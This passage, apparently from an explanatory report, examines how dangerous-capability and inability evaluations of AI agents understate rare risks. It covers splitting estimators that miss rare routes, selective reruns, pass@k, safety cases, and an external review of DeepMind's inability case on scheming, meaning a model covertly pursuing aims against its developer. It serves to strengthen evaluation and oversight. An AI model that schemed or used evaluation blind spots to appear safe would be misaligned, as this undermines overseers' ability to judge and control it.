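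*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a later stage, when a model that looked safe in testing will receive far more queries from users. For each test query, the evaluator measures the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The method then predicts the highest such probability, Q(n), that n queries would contain, using

ln(1/Q(n)) ≈ c × n^(−b)

where c and b are fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. The exponent halves each time the number of queries rises a hundredfold, so the forecast for a million queries is 10⁻².

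Because the fit uses only ten values, chance differences between test sets can move the forecast up or down, and according to the paper, a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail. A rare kind of query would more consistently make the forecast too low. If one query in 100,000 makes a harmful answer almost certain, a test with 1,000 queries will contain none of that kind 99% of the time, and the ten highest values will then all come from ordinary queries. A million queries from users would include about ten of the dangerous kind.

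## Judging a claim that a model cannot do a task

A claim that a model cannot do a task relies on the estimated success probability being below some limit. Estimates of rare events are usually too low, so they can support this claim even when it is false. It is much safer to claim that a model can do a task because an unbiased estimate is far above the limit, since Markov's inequality limits how often large overestimates occur but not large underestimates.

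### A decision with the two-route numbers

Suppose the two-route example describes an AI agent attempting a dangerous task, with a true success rate of 0.00006 per attempt. Its developer will release the agent if a single splitting evaluation estimates the rate at no more than 0.00003. The true rate is twice that limit, but about 95% of evaluations miss route B and return about 0.00001, which would lead the developer to release the agent.

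After release, users make 10,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 (typical estimate) | 10% |
| 0.00003 (limit) | 26% |
| 0.00006 (true rate) | 45% |

For about the same computing time, the developer could have run 100,000 plain attempts. The agent would then pass only if it succeeded three times or fewer, which would happen in 15% of evaluations.

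A pass from the splitting evaluation is also very weak evidence that an agent is safe. A safer agent with only route A, and so a true success rate of 0.00001, would practically always pass, but this dangerous one also passes 95% of the time. If a reviewer initially thinks the two are equally likely, a pass should lower the probability of having the dangerous one only from 50% to 49%. An estimate far above the limit would be nearly conclusive evidence of the dangerous agent, because the safer one hardly ever produces such an estimate.

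*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes similar calculations for benchmarks of harmful prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, a benchmark of 520 prompts will produce no harmful answers 94.9% of the time. If the rate is one in 100, the same benchmark will produce none only 0.5% of the time, so getting none is good evidence against a rate that high.

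### Habits that make the error more likely

Stopping when the results look stable makes the reported figure too low on average. Suppose the developer repeats the evaluation until three in a row show no jump. In 86% of cases the first three all miss route B, and the developer stops with a figure of 0.00001. Otherwise a high estimate appears, and the developer continues until three low ones follow. Even if the developer averages every result, the reported figure has a mean of about 0.00004 instead of 0.00006, because a high estimate always leads to more evaluations, which dilute it. If the developer reports only the last three results, the figure is always about 0.00001.

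In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar rule, that evaluators keep improving an agent's prompts, tools and training until they see no spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. This rule concerns how hard to try to bring out the model's ability, not how many attempts to run, but it too depends on how the results look. They do not measure how often evaluators stop too early, so the size of this effect in practice is a matter of argument.

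*Explaining away a high result.* In the two-route example, a high estimate looks like a faulty evaluation. Suppose the developer reruns every evaluation the agent fails and keeps the second result. The rerun will usually miss route B, so the share of decisions that pass the agent rises from 95% to 99.8%. Although each run is unbiased, rerunning only the high results biases the reported figures downward, to an average of about 0.000012, a fifth of the true rate.

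Rerunning from the saved state in which the attempt reached level 1, to see whether new copies also succeed, would be much more informative. The developer should also read the successful runs to rule out a grading error, and apply the same scrutiny to evaluations that pass the agent.

The evidence that developers scrutinize results selectively consists mostly of arguments about their motives. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons for outside review.

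*Reporting one evaluation instead of the spread.* This habit is better documented. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes work on AI agents for relying too often on a single run and too rarely stating the number of runs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, though Kaur calls the review preliminary. Both sources show that readers could not check the unreported spread, but neither shows that it was wide.

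A common summary of agent results can also make missing evidence look like evidence of inability. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With c successes in N runs, the usual estimate is

1 − (ways to choose k of the N − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all N runs)

As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the pass@k estimate is zero for every k if there were no successes. An agent that fails all 100 of its runs therefore has an estimated pass@100 of zero. This is not a reliable prediction about the next hundred attempts, because the agent's true success rate could easily be 1%.

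### How published inability arguments treat uncertainty

Developers usually make inability claims as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale in which the estimated probability of a catastrophe during deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. This definition requires an estimate, not an upper bound, and the paper's account of inability arguments does not specify a required number of attempts.

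Clymer and colleagues ask instead for a "margin of safety", which developers show by testing easier versions of the dangerous task and its components. This margin measures difficulty, and they give no way to convert it into a probability. In the two-route example, it would help only if someone tested the second half of route B, where the agent succeeds half the time. They accept that the experts who look for dangerous strategies will inevitably miss some. They propose that other experts write "risk cases" arguing that the system is dangerous, which evaluators would read alongside the safety case.

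Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. They chose a qualitative limit on risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. They treat each claim as true or false and leave probabilities to future work. Their safety margin consists of cautious capability thresholds. They assume several claims of completeness without evidence, including the claim that evaluators have identified every main reason a test might understate the model's ability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a general method for judging confidence, to this template and discusses what to do about the doubts that remain.

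In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case about *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents the findings of six outside reviewers, who each worked about one day a week for three months. They looked for ways to cause severe harm without such stealth, and cited two accidents. One was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update affected 8.5 million computers. The other was a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, though this is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

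The CrowdStrike case casts doubt on the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. It points to a route that the original argument left out, though it doesn't show how likely a model would be to cause such an accident. More thorough tests of the model's stealth would not have revealed this route.

Some later guidance still compares an estimate directly with a limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists confidence bounds among the uses of statistics, but in one example an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from 9 failures in 50 tests, the 95% upper bound would be 0.29, and the system would not qualify. With 36 failures in 200 tests, the estimate would be the same, but the bound would be 0.23 and the system would qualify.

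Phuong and colleagues did publish a bound in 2024, for the task in which two models failed ten runs at each of four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, it put the chance of completing the whole task in one try below one in 2,700. This was a 97.5% credible bound. Such a bound depends on assumed probabilities for the unknown success rates, and this one assumed that all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely. Unlike a confidence bound, it does not limit how often the method is wrong for a given true rate. It also covers only a single try. If the chance of success were one in 2,700, then 10,000 independent tries would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

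Developers' own reports on new models, often called system cards, have been uneven. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard whose 28 criteria include measures of uncertainty and the number of runs. They chose these spring 2025 reports because they were among the most detailed then available. All three reports used versions of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None stated concretely what result would overturn its conclusions about the model's abilities.

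Exact counts can still leave the important rate unknown. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

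International guidance is clearer about the direction of the error than its size. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on how harmful a model could be, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It adds that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk.

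### Objections and replies

An unbiased estimator's errors tend to cancel over many evaluations, but not if we count only the agents that pass because their estimates were low. Suppose 100 agents each have a true success rate of 0.00006. About 95 get estimates near 0.00001 and five get estimates near 0.001, so the average over all 100 is about right. But the developer doesn't release the five with high estimates. If the other 95 each make 10,000 attempts, their estimates imply that about 9 of them will succeed at least once, while the true figure is about 43.

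Developers may also give an agent more help in testing than it would have in use, which should raise the estimate, sometimes enough to change the decision. If better prompts and tools made success from level 1 on route A ten times as likely, the typical estimate would be 0.0001, and the developer would block the agent. If they only doubled the chance of success, the typical estimate would be 0.00002, and the agent would still pass.

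Clymer and colleagues note that training a model on human demonstrations may fail to reveal an ability if the model would use a different strategy. When an expert guides the agent instead, correcting for that help can lower the estimate by more than the help raised it, as happened in the expert best-of-N estimates of Højmark and colleagues.

A good progress score can remove most of the skew, but only if it ranks the right attempts higher early enough. In the two-route example, a perfect score at level 1 would change nothing in the 95% of evaluations where no attempt reaches level 1 by route B. Suppose the evaluator knows of an earlier stage on route B. One attempt in 100 reaches that stage, and one in 100 of those continues to level 1. Making 100 copies of each attempt at that stage reduces the chance of missing route B from 95% to about 4%. This requires knowing that the stage matters, which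 the original evaluator did not. Even with a perfect score, adaptive splitting leaves some skew unless each evaluation uses many attempts.

The strongest objection is that false alarms also do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. A strict upper bound can cause such false alarms. To show with 95% confidence, by counting successes alone, that an agent's success rate is below 0.00003, an evaluator has to see it fail about 100,000 attempts in a row. An agent with a true rate of 0.00001 would succeed at least once, and so fail the test, 63% of the time. More attempts reduce false alarms without weakening the guarantee. With 600,000 attempts, the evaluator can allow up to ten successes and keep 95% confidence, and the same agent would fail the test only 4% of the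 time.

The harm from false alarms is still a poor reason to rely on the splitting estimate. Kaur calculates how much evidence a decision needs by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If the dangerous and safer agents are equally likely at the start, releasing after one pass makes sense only if releasing the dangerous agent is at most about 5% worse than needlessly delaying the safer one. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer needs 93 passes in a row. For harms that would occur about once in 100 trials, by contrast, a few hundred clean trials may be enough, and demanding far more would be hard to justify.

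### Questions for a reviewer

1. *Which routes did the developer consider?* Reviewers should make their own list before reading the developer's, and look especially for routes that are hard to begin but easy to finish. If a route is missing, the claim should wait until someone has started the agent partway along it. Any successes there would mean that the claim depends on how rarely the agent reaches that point.

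2. *How many starting attempts were there?* The number of copies does not answer this. Even if none of 500 starting attempts enters an unlisted route, the agent could enter it at up to 200 times the limit in the example. About 100,000 starting attempts with no entries would bring that figure down to the limit. The reviewer should also ask whether the developer fixed the number in advance, since an interval calculated for a fixed number is unreliable if the developer stopped when the results looked stable.

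3. *What share of the estimate do the largest results supply?* If one starting attempt supplies nearly all of it, the figure is too uncertain to support approval, and the developer should rerun from that attempt's saved states. An even spread should not change the verdict, because it is also what an evaluation that missed a route would show. The reviewer needs to see every evaluation, including any that the developer discarded or repeated. If the only evaluations above the limit are among the discarded ones, the claim fails unless the developer can demonstrate a specific fault in each.

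4. *Would the evaluation have caught a model that can do the task?* Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. If that model usually passes too, a pass for the new model means very little.

5. *Is the figure an estimate or a bound, and how many attempts does it cover?* An estimate below the limit leaves the claim unresolved. A bound supports it only at the scale of expected use. To keep the total chance of a success below 1% over 10,000 independent attempts, the bound for each attempt has to be about one in a million.

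6. *What did the developer assume about unseen routes?* In the two-route example, the agent passes only if the developer assumes that there are none. With an allowance for routes that none of the 500 starting attempts took, the bound rises to about 0.006, and the same data no longer support the claim.
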